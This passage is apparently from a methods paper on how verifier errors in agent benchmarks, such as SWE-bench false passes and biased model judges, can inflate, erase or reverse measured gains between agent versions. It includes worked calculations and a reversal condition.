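| False rejections only | *r* = 13.8% | *r* = 0 |
| False rejections only | *r* = 22.4% | *r* = 10% |
| False acceptances only | *a* = 0 | *a* = 16% |
| False acceptances only | *a* = 10% | *a* = 24.4% |
| One kind in each arm | *r* = 7.4%, *a* = 0 | *a* = 8.7%, *r* = 0 |

Whether such differences are plausible depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the strengthened tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each leading agent's passes. If the baseline had the lowest rate and the new method the highest, false passes would account for 5.4 points of the baseline's score and 13.5 points of the new method's, and the 8-point gain would disappear. If both had the median rate of 17.7%, the gain would shrink by only 1.4 points. An 8-point gain on this benchmark would therefore probably remain after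 correction, but not for every pair of agents.

A cruder calculation needs only a cap on the share of wrong verdicts. If at most 3% of each arm's verdicts are wrong, the gap can be off by at most 6 points, so at least 2 of the 8 points remain. With a cap of 4%, errors could account for the whole gain. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a study of how researchers design benchmarks, applies this kind of test to changes between 2024 and 2026. Four of the larger increases remain positive if up to 5% of the labels in each year are wrong, but some smaller changes could be either increases or decreases.

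Sampling error lowers the tipping point. If the 95% interval for the measured gain runs from 3 to 13 points, a 3-point difference in net verifier error is enough to make the data compatible with no gain.

When a verifier distinguishes correct runs from incorrect ones poorly, a smaller change in its error rates can reverse a comparison between two versions of an agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* derives the condition for this reversal. Take the change in the verifier's pass rate on correct runs, weighted by the new version's true success rate, and add the change in *a*, its pass rate on incorrect runs, weighted by the new version's failure rate. The comparison reverses if this sum opposes the true gap and exceeds *J* times its size, where *J* is the verifier's pass rate on correct runs minus *a*, measured on the old version. Reversing a true gain of 8 points therefore takes a sum of more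 than 7.2 points when *J* is 0.9, but only more than 3.2 when *J* is 0.4.

In the same study, one model judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own verifier ignored. Reading a sample of each agent's rejected runs could reveal such a habit, which a single accuracy figure for the judge would hide.
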